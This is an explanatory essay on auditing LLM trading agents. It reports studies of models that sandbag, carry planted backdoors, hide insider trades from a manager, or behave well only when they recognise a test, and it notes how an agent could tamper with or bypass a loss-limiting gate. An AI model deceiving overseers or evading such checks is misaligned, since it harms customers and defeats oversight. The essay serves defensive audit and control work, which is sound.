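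Human auditors have struggled as well. In a UK AI Security Institute exercise, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team five models, two of which had learned to perform badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. An agent that trades carefully only during an audit would pose a similar problem. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three. The probes correctly flagged one underperforming model, but they also raised false alarms over harmless habits, such as double negatives, that the opposing team had trained into the models.

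In another 80 hours, the team could also train the models, and it got two of the five right, where random guessing would average two and a half. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every underperforming model, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming. It is therefore better for removing the problem than for detecting it. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter later helped distinguish the two underperforming models, which described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their replies with the adapter, compared with 15.8% for models without the fault.

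In such experiments, an interpretability tool may get credit for something the auditor could have learned by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on up to four of ten listed facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some gave none. The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

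When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. Otherwise, the best tools estimated how much a small change in each fact would affect the decision, and they improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove that a tool can improve the best possible accuracy by at most

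√(*I*/2),

where *I* is the information its output contains about the decision, beyond what the auditor already has from the examples, the explanation and the new case itself. If *I* is 0.02 (in natural units), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the auditor knows, *I* is zero and so is the gain.

The teams that develop these methods have changed their aims accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes nearly complete reverse-engineering of a network as still far out of reach, though the DeepMind team doesn't rule it out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to fully understand networks' mechanisms towards safety uses that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One such use is investigating why a model misbehaved. A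 broker who has to explain a puzzling trade might benefit from that sooner than from a general certificate of good behaviour.

### Proving a property of a network

A formal proof would cover contexts that nobody has run. To verify a network *f<sub>w</sub>* is to prove that for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *f<sub>w</sub>(x)* lies in a permitted set *Y*. Suppose a tiny network receives ROAR's percentage fall *x*, between 0 and 10, and computes the dollars to spend as

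50 · max(0, *x* − 2) − 50 · max(0, *x* − 4).

We want to prove that the network never spends more than $100. A quick method is to bound each term separately. The first term is at most 400 and the second never adds to it, so the network never spends more than $400. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the $100 limit. Splitting the inputs into cases gives a tighter bound. The network spends nothing for a fall of up to 2%, between nothing and $100 from 2% to 4%, and exactly $100 above 4%. This proves the limit for every *x*, including values we never tried.

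Checking every case can be impractical because each "max" is a unit that can be on or off, so 300 units have up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that determining whether a network of such units can violate a given property is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and none exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Some networks are still manageable, and Katz and colleagues' program verified properties of networks with 300 units each, from a collision-avoidance system for drones.

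Later tools handle much larger networks if the property is narrow. In 2022, the field's annual competition included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but such tests usually cover small changes to a given picture. Llama 3.3 70B has about 500 times as many weights, and an auditor of a trading agent would want *X* to contain every news story, price history and customer instruction.

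Even with unlimited computing power, the auditor would have to define *Y*. "Never order more than $2,000 of stock" is easy to define, but ordinary code outside the network can enforce it without a proof about the weights. "Trades prudently" has no formal definition. Spending $100 on ROAR after a 2.2% fall may be sensible for one customer and foolish for another who needs the money for rent next week. Defining prudence as never losing money would fail, because careful investors lose money too, and an agent that never traded would meet the definition. Any formula precise enough to prove would describe something narrower than prudence, and the proof would cover only that narrower property.

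### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The methods so far work only if the weights contain some trace of the problem that a skilled auditor could find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that there may be no such trace when the person who trained the model is dishonest. In their example, a bank orders a loan classifier from an outside company, which builds in a backdoor with a secret key. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by altering it very slightly, but the classifier appears normal to everyone else.

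Their first theorem shows, assuming only that secure digital signatures exist, that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier. Someone who lacks the key and can only query the classifier cannot find, in any realistic amount of computing time, an input on which the original and altered versions differ. A customer of a closed model is in this position, but someone who could inspect the weights might still notice the backdoor.

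The second result applies even when the auditor has all the weights and the training data. For certain simple models, no efficient test can distinguish a clean model from one with a backdoor. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for one method of training classifiers on random features and for random networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and about structure hidden in random data are hard to solve.

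The theorems imply that a clean audit can't rule out a backdoor if the auditor doesn't trust whoever trained the model. They also limit formal verification, because no efficient procedure can certify that a classifier resists small changes to its input unless it can distinguish a resistant classifier from one with a backdoor. The theorems don't imply that ordinary models contain backdoors or that honest training produces them by accident, and the second theorem has not been proved for language models.

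To use a backdoor in a trading agent, the key holder would need to get altered text into the agent's context, and a news item or public message might be enough. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest some defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The customer could demand proof that the training was done correctly, with random numbers the trainer did not choose. If the customer knows roughly how large the secret alterations are, they could also add random noise to the inputs, though it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a headline. A little further training may not help, because the first kind of backdoor can survive it.

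Cruder hidden behaviours are easier to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a detector that needs no information about the trigger or the behaviour. Its evaluation used 518 groups of prompts. A language model wrote them without knowing the triggers, but the same model also judged which groups were relevant. The detector had trouble distinguishing a hidden tendency to cheat on graded tasks from the effects of training on such tasks.

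*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven of the AuditBench models it tested. The researchers selected these from 13, keeping only models that showed the hidden behaviour in more than half of their replies to the trigger prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. A trading agent that only occasionally misread its customer's instruction would not have passed this screening.

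## What testing the agent and reading its explanations can establish

An auditor who can't predict an agent's behaviour from its code or weights can still run the agent in many situations and count its failures. Behavioural tests like this don't require access to the weights, so they also work for closed models. The auditor first has to define a failure that someone can recognise from the record, such as an order the customer's instruction did not allow.

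### What a clean record proves

If an agent's test sessions are independent and each has the same chance *p* of a failure, the chance of completing *n* sessions without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean sessions the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean sessions, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean sessions.

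Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how many agents are running. If each of the roughly 200,000 Robinhood customers with agents ran one session a day, that rate would mean 2,000 failures a day. A rate of one in a million would mean one failure every five days.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a rare fault has become rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the hypothesis that a model fails in 0.1% of trials with the hypothesis that it fails in 0.05%. A clean record over 520 trials is 0.77 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so an auditor who started with even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of about 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same record would lower that probability to about 7%. An auditor can prove that the agent is capable of a failure by finding one reproducible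 case, but no clean record is enough to rule the failure out.

Three million sessions would be cheap to simulate. Nandi and colleagues paid $18.60 for the model calls in their 1,680 sessions, or about 1.1 cents each. At that price, three million would cost about $33,000, although each session covered only 12 minutes of trading. It is much harder to make the sessions independent of each other and similar to the market in which the agent will trade.

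### Why repeated sessions count for less

Replaying one trading day many times measures how often the model's random choices go wrong on that day. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), which tests trading strategies designed by language models, reports that these strategies give stable results, whereas results swing unpredictably between runs when a model trades directly. However, the replays provide almost no information about other days. Suppose the agent misbehaves only when a stock opens far below its previous close. If no stock did so on the replayed day, an auditor could run 300 replays and all of them would be clean.

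Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition with an effective sample size,

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of sessions on each price path and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same path. With 300 sessions on 15 paths, *m* is 20. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 sessions are worth about 29 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. An auditor who has seen no failures can't estimate *ρ* from the record, so it is safest to assume that *ρ* is 1 and count only the paths. Fifteen clean paths leave room for a failure rate of 18%.

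The unit of counting can substantially change the bound on an error rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false positives among 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. Counting each component separately in each operating regime gives 54 results with no false positives and a bound of 5.4%, from the same experiment. The paper bases its safety claim on the count of 20 components.

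Nandi and colleagues calculated their margins of error by price path for this reason. They simulated three kinds of market, in which other traders withdraw their orders, a trend reverses, or the price jumps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded on five paths of each kind. When its task was to buy a fixed quantity of stock, it set off no alerts in 120 sessions. Those sessions covered only 15 paths, and half the sessions had a gate that could have prevented an alert whatever the model did, so they are weaker evidence for an alert rate below 2.5% than their number suggests.

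The result also didn't carry over to another task. When Sonnet acted as a market maker in the same kinds of market, without a gate, it traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions because it placed new orders that matched its own earlier ones. An auditor who tested only the buying task would have had no warning of this.

### Why a bound from past markets may not hold

Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2023), in *Black-Box Model Risk in Finance*, point out that markets have only one history. Nobody can observe what prices would have done if a bank had not failed or a central bank had acted a day later. The rules and participants also change, and the data contain few of the rare events that matter most. Their chapter is about pricing and hedging options with neural networks, but an auditor of a trading agent has to work with the same history.

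Let *q* be the share of future sessions that take place in a crash. The agent's overall failure rate is then

(1 − *q*) · *r*<sub>calm</sub> + *q* · *r*<sub>crash</sub>.

If all 300 clean sessions came from calm markets, they put an upper bound of 1% on *r*<sub>calm</sub> but no bound on *r*<sub>crash</sub>. If the agent fails in every crash, and 2% of future sessions are crashes, the overall rate could be almost 3%. Most of the failures would also happen during crashes, when a mistake costs most.

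Simulated crashes can fill part of the gap, but the simulator is a model of the market and may misrepresent how a crash develops. Testing at live prices avoids this problem but covers very little time. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five models trade with pretend money at live prices from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Each agent made decisions every four hours, or about 180 times, but all the agents were tested on the same month of prices.

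The ranking of the models by return changed repeatedly during that month. Returns were also a poor guide to how well a model followed the rules. In the version of the test with explicit trading rules, GPT-5.4 gained 5.74% and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.77%, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.634 for following the rules and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.847, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's pass rate on the hard rules, which it was never supposed to break, was 68.2%.

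An auditor can test the agent in the situations most likely to make it fail, such as an unadjusted share split, a false headline or an ambiguous instruction. In Kaur's illustrative example, a procedure brings out a fault 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in a safe one. A single clean trial then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary trials for a fault with a rate of 0.1%. The method depends on the gap between the two rates, so a procedure that makes every model fail can't distinguish a safe one from an unsafe one. Targeted tests also don't measure how often the agent will fail in ordinary use, because the auditor chose the situations for being difficult.

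### The insider-trading experiment and its successors

In the best-known test of this targeted kind, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager at an invented firm. The model was under pressure to perform, received a tip about an unannounced merger, and later had to report to its manager. Nothing in the prompt told it to lie. GPT-4 bought the stock and left the tip out of its report. A check on the order alone would not have caught this, because the same purchase would have been lawful without the tip. Changing the standing instructions, from ones that encouraged profit to ones that strongly discouraged insider trading, substantially changed how often the model made the trade.

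Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, reran the scenario at a much larger scale with seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times per model. They also compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one gathered information, another recommended a strategy and the last made the decision. Another language model judged the outcomes, and a human reviewer agreed with it on all 700 sampled runs.

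| Pressure on the agents | Insider trades, one agent | Insider trades, team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Existential pressure | 41.5% | 95.6% |
| Low risk of detection | 45.4% | 67.5% |
| High risk of detection | 22.1% | 61.5% |
| Strong earlier refusal | 33.1% | 59.7% |
| Weak earlier refusal | 35.0% | 57.0% |
| All runs | 35.4% | 68.2% |

Single agents that made the trade concealed the reason in 90.8% of their reports. When Amy then asked directly whether they had known about the merger, 96.5% of those that had concealed the reason continued to deceive her. Teams were far more likely to make the trade, but those that made it hid the reason about as often as single agents did.

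Ethical instructions reduced deception but did not reliably prevent it. Single agents traded, hid the reason and maintained the deception in 7% of runs with ethical instructions, compared with 60% with ruthless ones. For teams, the figures were 37% and 83%. A broker that tested one agent with ethical instructions would have badly underestimated how often a team of three would deceive. Further training on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, reduced the overall rate of sustained deception from 31% to 6% for single agents and from 62% to 15% for teams.

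These models are much weaker than the ones that brokers' customers can now connect. In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, on 1,532 tasks from 28 professional fields. None of the tasks copied the insider-trading scenario. In a typical task, a tool reports that a file does not exist, and the agent either admits this or pretends to have downloaded the file. Each task had a neutral version and a version with an inducement to deceive, such as a deadline, a reward, weak checking or a conflicting goal.

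Every model deceived more often with the inducement. On tasks with tools, GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate rose from 2.2% to 36.8% and Claude Opus 5's from 9.3% to 36.0%. On long tasks with several stages, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3.1%, the second-lowest of the nine models, to 99.6%, the highest. Tasks in finance and management had an average deception rate of 72.7% with an inducement. On the tool tasks, rewards were the most effective inducement for eight of the nine models. This is worrying for trading agents, because their normal work is to seek a reward.

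*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model that knows the rules submits an order that breaks them. Each model started with a simulated $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten days, while ordinary code checked every order. The code rejected an average of 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Some of these rejections were hard to avoid because the prompt left out details such as how many shares the agent had bought that day. When the researchers supplied the missing details, the rates were still 7.8% for Astra and 12.3% for Fable.

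Astra may owe some of its lower rate to inactivity, since it submitted no orders in 42.5% of sessions, compared with 10.7% for Fable. Its rejection rate also varied widely with a few words in the prompt, from 3.2% with a conservative persona to 14.6% with an aggressive one, although the two groups of sessions did not use the same price paths. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model and prompt tested, and a customer who adds "be aggressive" may be using an agent that nobody has tested.

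### Did the model intend to deceive?

Some researchers doubt that such experiments show deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit or deny doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks deceitful even though neither coin flip is meant to mislead anyone. In the 2023 experiment, the prompt supplied the role, the goal and the temptation. On this view, GPT-4 continued a story about a dishonest trader, and the result is no evidence that the model had a dishonest aim of its own.

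Shkolnikov tested parts of this argument on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, using the same merger story. One result supports the objection. The models preferred concealment more when told outright to credit public analysis and leave out the tip than when given only a goal and a motive, by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

Both models leaned more towards hiding the tip when Amy did not already know about it, by 33 points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, even when hiding it brought no financial gain. The size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. Still, the coin-flip comparison looks too simple, because a model that produced false statements at random would not have responded to what Amy knew.

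A customer may not care which account is right, because an illegal trade or a false report does the same damage whether the model intended it or was playing a role. Shkolnikov accepts that deceptive behaviour can do harm without intent, and gives the example of old poker-playing computers, which took gamblers' money.

The cause of the concealment matters for predicting what the agent will do next. If the concealment comes from the role in the prompt, a broker might reduce it by rewriting the prompt, and a test with an invented role is weak evidence about an agent with a different role. If a model had a lasting aim of its own, it could hide that aim throughout the audit, and a new prompt might not help. Shkolnikov argues that no existing experiment can establish that a deceptive aim belongs to the model itself. An auditor can avoid part of this dispute by testing the agent with the exact prompt,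 tools and sampling settings it will use to trade real money.

The sampling settings belong on that list because they can produce a false report by themselves. In a separate experiment, Shkolnikov asked the models yes-or-no questions about a record in their context. In cases where the settings left the less probable answer available, about one in five answers was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. Stricter settings would often have ruled out the false answer.

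### When the model recognises the test

All the statistics above assume that the agent behaves in a test as it would in use. If it instead recognises a share *r* of the tests, behaves perfectly in those, and fails at its true rate *f* in the rest, the auditor measures a failure rate of (1 − *r*)*f*. If *r* is 90%, 300 clean sessions show only that *f* is below 10%. If the agent recognises every test, the sessions show nothing about *f*.

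Running more test sessions doesn't solve this problem. Kaur notes that if a model switches to one cautious policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, every session gives information only about that policy. Anthropic's steering experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that this change in behavior can be large enough to hide a fault completely.

A test that offers a model too many inducements to deceive can produce a misleadingly good result. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tasks with one inducement, then added three more, one at a time. With one inducement, the model deceived in 58.7% of cases and refused in 24.2%. With all four, it deceived in only 19.3% and refused in 57.0%. Many of its replies contained safety warnings, and Xu and colleagues think the accumulated inducements made the manipulation obvious. The model may have been reacting to a suspicious request rather than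 to a suspected test, and it might have refused a real customer too. But an auditor who used only the version with all four inducements would have measured about a third of the deception rate that a single, ordinary-looking reward produced.

Nandi and colleagues got a similar result when they asked Sonnet 5.5 to design orders that would mislead other traders and evade the simulator's surveillance. The prompt stated this purpose, and the model refused in all 240 rounds. The researchers do not count the refusals as evidence that the surveillance works, since a person or a search program could still find such orders.

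The auditor can make a test hard for the agent to recognise by running the real harness on live data and blocking each order just before it is sent. Up to the first order, the model's context is the same as in real use. After that, the auditor has to invent fills and account balances, which gradually diverge from what the market would have produced. An agent that looks up its past trades in an outside source could also find that they never took place.

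### The agent's explanations as evidence

Unlike a conventional program, a trading agent can explain its orders in plain language, but these explanations are not a safe substitute for readable code. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek V4 Pro was trading in a simulated Chinese market where prices could move no more than 10% in a day. The stock had risen 15.4%, and the model wrote that this was far beyond the limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price, stating that the order complied with all regulatory constraints, and only the check on the order stopped the sale.

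Such explanations can also mislead a reviewer. Luo and colleagues gave four models 256 of DeepSeek's orders, half of which the code had rejected, and asked whether each order was acceptable. When Claude Fable saw only the rules, the account and the order, it wrongly approved 6.25% of the rejected orders. When it also saw the trader's reasons, the rate rose to 14.84%. Adding an instruction to explicitly check the order reduced the rate to 1.56%. The other three models showed no clear effect. None of the wrong approvals involved the price limit, so the example above would probably not have fooled the models. They mostly missed problems that required arithmetic on the account, such as too few shares or too much borrowing.

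An explanation that the agent writes after a trade is especially doubtful, because the trade is already in the model's context and the model may produce a reason to fit it. Shkolnikov demonstrated this by telling models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same text in its context, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When he asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten, and the model's explanations supported whichever answer it had given. When he put a choice and a reason into the context beforehand, the model reported that reason correctly. The models could therefore report a reason that existed, but they also supplied one when none existed.

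A reason that the model writes before the order is more likely to have caused it than one written afterward, because the model generates the order from a context that includes that reason. The model can also be more honest in this earlier text than in its official report. In one of Onyame and colleagues' runs, Llama 3.1 70B wrote in its private reasoning that it had used inside information and needed to answer Amy without revealing this. It then told her that its algorithms had identified strong potential in the stock. An auditor with both texts would have found the lie immediately. But a model doesn't have to write down its plan, so a lack of incriminating notes doesn't prove that an agent is honest.

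The auditor can test a stated reason by experiment. Suppose the agent says it bought ROAR because the price had fallen by 2.2%. The auditor can check that figure against the log. To find out whether the fall caused the purchase, the auditor can change it to 1%, leave the rest of the context unchanged, and run the model many times. If the model buys just as often, the stated reason was not the real one, or at least was not necessary for the purchase. The experiment covers one decision at a time, so it is more useful for investigating a disputed trade than for certifying an agent in advance.

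This only works if the log is complete and nobody can alter it afterwards. Xia and colleagues argue that agents' explanations of risk must rest on verifiable measurements and unchangeable logs to match traditional risk reports for an audit. An auditor can check a statement like "exposure is $97.80" against the account, which makes it more useful than "exposure is moderate" by itself.

A log of an agent's reasons can be useful even if the reasons are false. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, converted agents' written plans into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and found that the plans drifted from their usual pattern before heavy losses. A firm could treat such drift as a warning to pause the agent and check its account, but it would have to learn from experience how often the drift means only that the market has changed.

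## How a limit outside the model bounds losses

A trading agent that passes its audit can still place a ruinous order in a situation nobody tested. With external enforcement, the firm or the customer assumes that it will, and puts a gate, a check that can refuse any order, between the agent and the market. The auditor then only has to work out the most damage the gate would allow.

### The argument and its five conditions

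Let *P* be the set of permitted sequences of orders, including the empty sequence. The gate keeps a record *s* of the orders it has admitted so far. When the agent proposes an order *o*, the gate sends it on only if *s* followed by *o* is in *P*. The sequence that reaches the market is always in *P*, because it starts empty and each proposal either leaves it unchanged or extends it to another sequence in *P*.

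The model only supplies proposals, and the argument holds for any proposals. The orders that reach the market will form a permitted sequence even if the provider replaces the model overnight, a dishonest trainer plants a backdoor in it, or it behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. In the worst-case formula, max *L(a, m)*, the gate keeps the set *A* of possible order sequences within *P*.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, build a gate for agents' tool calls on this principle. They treat the agent as a black box that may attempt anything, and they state what their guarantee depends on. For a trading agent, the argument needs five conditions:

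1. Every order passes through the gate.
2. The agent cannot alter the gate, raise its limits or clear its records.
3. The data that the gate uses, such as the account's positions, are true.
4. The gate can tell whether an order breaks the rule from the order itself and what has happened so far.
5. The rule captures the harm that the customer wants to prevent.

The requirements that nothing can bypass or tamper with the gate are much older than language models. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that had to check every attempt by a program to use protected data or devices, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. A trading agent that knows the customer's password could bypass a gate by logging in to the broker's website. If the gate runs on the same computer as an agent that can execute commands, the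 agent might edit the file containing the limit or delete the record of the day's losses.

Even if nobody has tampered with a gate, it can fail because its data is wrong. For example, if the report of a purchase never arrives, the gate will calculate with a position that is too small. Even with perfect data, some rules can't be checked from the orders so far, because they depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

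Palumbo and colleagues exclude mistakes in the rule from their guarantee. If the rule permits a harmful action, the gate will too. A language model translating a customer's plain-language instructions into formal rules may introduce such a mistake by leaving out a clause. They recommend checking that every instruction has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the instructions.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the agent is useful, because a gate that refused every order would prevent all trading losses but also all trades. On AgentDojo, a test in which agents read text containing malicious instructions, adding one of Palumbo and colleagues' policies reduced the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

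### A proof for an account that cannot borrow

Consider an account that can only buy shares with its own money and sell shares that it holds. The owner wants to lose no more than *B* = $20,000, although the account may contain more. The gate keeps two numbers:

- *L* is the net realised loss, meaning all losses on completed sales minus all gains.
- *C* is what the account paid for the shares it still holds, plus the most it could pay for buy orders that are still waiting.

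Every purchase must be a limit order, so the gate knows its maximum cost *q* in advance. The gate admits the purchase only if

*L* + *C* + *q* ≤ *B*.

It admits a sale only if the account holds the shares and has not already offered them in another order.

To prove that the account can't lose more than *B*, we first show that *L* + *C* never exceeds *B*. Both numbers start at zero. An admitted purchase adds *q* to *C*, and the gate admits it only if the new total is at most *B*. *C* falls if the order fills below its limit price or the agent cancels it. If shares that cost *c* sell for *r* dollars, *C* falls by *c* and *L* rises by *c* − *r*, so the total falls by *r*. Changes in the market price affect neither number.

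The account's total loss is *L* plus any loss on the shares it still holds. Those shares can't lose more than they cost, and their cost is part of *C*. The total loss is therefore at most *L* + *C*, which is at most $20,000. Fees are extra, unless the gate includes them in *q*.

Here is the gate at work on a few orders for ROAR:

| Order | Gate's decision | *L* afterwards | *C* afterwards | *L* + *C* |
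|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 200 shares at $50 | Admit | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Sell 200 shares at $35 | Admit | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Buy 300 shares at $60 | Refuse, since the total would be $21,000 | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Buy 280 shares at $60 | Admit | $3,000 | $16,800 | $19,800 |
| Sell 280 shares at $65 | Admit | $1,600 | $0 | $1,600 |

If ROAR had become worthless just before the last sale, the account would have lost $19,800. The gate does not assess whether any of these trades was sensible, and it let the agent sell at a 30% loss.

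*L* + *C* is the cash the account has spent or set aside for purchases, minus the cash it has received from sales. A separate account that holds $20,000 and can't borrow therefore has the same bound without any new code, as long as nobody adds money to it. The gate is useful when the agent trades in a larger account or the owner wants a limit below the balance.

The bound limits losses measured from the starting point, not from the account's highest value. If the agent has made $30,000, *L* is −$30,000 and the gate allows purchases of up to $50,000. The agent could then lose $50,000, of which $30,000 would be earlier gains.

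The gate has to add each purchase to *C* when it admits the order, before the order fills. Suppose *L* is zero, *C* is $15,000 and the agent sends two orders for $4,000 each. Either order would bring the total to $19,000, but both would bring it to $23,000. A gate that counted only completed purchases would admit both.

Several agents also need a common limit, because three agents with separate $20,000 gates can lose $60,000 between them. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose a similar rule for the computing budgets of teams of agents. An agent that delegates work can pass on only part of its own budget, so the team's total can't grow. They cite a team in which two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Trading costs are easier to limit exactly than computing costs, because the maximum cost of a limit order is known before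 it is sent, while nobody knows how much text a model will produce until it has finished.

### Where the proof fails

The proof depends on shares never losing more than they cost, which isn't true of a short sale. The purchase rule can make the loss worse. If the agent sells 100 shares of ROAR short at $50 and the price rises to $400, the gate will block the $40,000 order that would close the position, and the loss could keep growing. A gate for short sales would need a different rule, and probably an assumption about how far the price can jump before someone closes the position.

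A $20,000 limit that resets every day also allows a total loss of more than $20,000. If the gate sets *L* back to zero each morning, the bound for *n* days is *nB*, so an agent losing $20,000 a day can empty a $100,000 account in a five-day trading week. A daily limit still gives the owner time to notice and stop the agent, but the total loss then depends on how quickly the owner acts.

### Gates at brokers and trading firms

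American brokers have had to operate gates for more than a decade. The SEC, the American securities regulator, introduced Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. The rule covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that pass on their customers' orders. It applies whether a person or a program wrote the order.

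The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes two kinds of financial check that the rule requires. The broker needs controls reasonably designed to stop orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total credit or capital threshold. It also needs controls against mistaken orders, such as apparent duplicates or orders with an abnormal price or size. Other controls cover regulatory requirements. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify it.

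According to the National Law Review, SEC staff say a broker may hand specific regulatory controls to a client only if the client is also a broker, is better placed to operate them and isn't trading for its own account. A retail customer's agent could not meet those requirements.

These checks mainly protect the broker and the market. They might not catch the agent that misread its instruction and kept buying ROAR, because none of its $98 orders has an abnormal price or size, and orders five minutes apart may not look like duplicates.

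RTS 6, the European regulation on algorithmic trading, is more specific. Article 15, which Britain retains in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, lists four checks for each order before it enters the market. A price collar blocks an order whose price is too far from a reference price. With a 5% collar and a reference price of $50, a firm could not send an order to buy ROAR at $60. Two other checks cap the order's value and its number of shares, and the fourth limits how many messages the firm can send.

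These four checks alone don't bound the total loss. An agent with a cap of $5,000 per order could place 78 orders in a day and spend $390,000. The article therefore also requires firms to set market and credit risk limits based on their capital and risk tolerance. The European Commission requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. If the algorithm has many open positions, this is harder than refusing its next order.

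### Gates built for trading agents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, built a gate into Raven-Agent, which trades on the prediction market Polymarket. Each contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a buyer can't lose more than the stake. The model estimates the event's probability, and ordinary code chooses the trades, calculates the stakes and checks every order against five constraints:

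- a cap on the size of each trade
- a cap on the total of all open positions
- a cap on all contracts about the same event
- a stop-loss, which closes a position after it has lost a set fraction of its cost
- a halt on new positions when the account has fallen too far from its highest value

The three caps hold whatever the model's estimate is. This matters because Raven-Agent calculates each stake from that estimate, using a quarter of the Kelly formula:

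stake = ¼ × (*p* − price) / (1 − price) × bankroll,

where *p* is the model's probability. With a bankroll of $1,000 and a price of 50 cents, an estimate of 60% gives a stake of $50. If the model is wrongly certain and estimates 99%, the stake rises to $245, and only a cap that ignores the estimate can reduce it.

The stop-loss and the halt give weaker protection. A contract can drop from 50 cents to nothing as soon as the result is announced, leaving no chance to sell before it falls. The halt prevents new trades, but existing positions can keep losing money.

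In a replay of archived decisions, the full Raven-Agent system made 42 trades and earned 15.9% on the money it staked. Buying every contract that the model considered underpriced, at $10 each, lost 10.7%. Raven-Agent's 42 trades would have lost 4.7% at $10 each, so its gain came from the choice of stakes. With so few trades, this is weak evidence for the constraints. A live test by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, is more relevant. Six leading models each traded $10,000 on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days, and all six lost between 16% and 31%. They often ignored the risk guidance in their prompts. The only risk controls that held were the two in the code: a 15% cap per market and a check that the account could pay.

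Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, designed a gate that can reduce an order instead of refusing it. In their example, the agent asks to commit half its funds with a leverage of five, so that its positions are worth five times the money behind them. The market is volatile and the software behind the request comes from a doubtful source. The gate cuts the leverage to one and the order to 20% of the normal budget, accepts a smaller price difference, and makes the agent wait two minutes before trading again. In mathematical terms, it replaces the requested action with the nearest permitted one.

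They also prove a bound on the loss in a single time step. If the loss can't grow faster than *K* times the exposure, and the gate limits exposure to *E*, the extra loss from trading is at most *KE*. With an exposure of $5,000 and price moves of no more than 10%, that is $500 a step. But the bound applies to each step separately. In a market that never closes, a day has 96 steps of 15 minutes, so a day's losses could reach $48,000 if the account had enough money. The proof also doesn't cover the exchange's rules for closing positions when a trader's collateral runs low.

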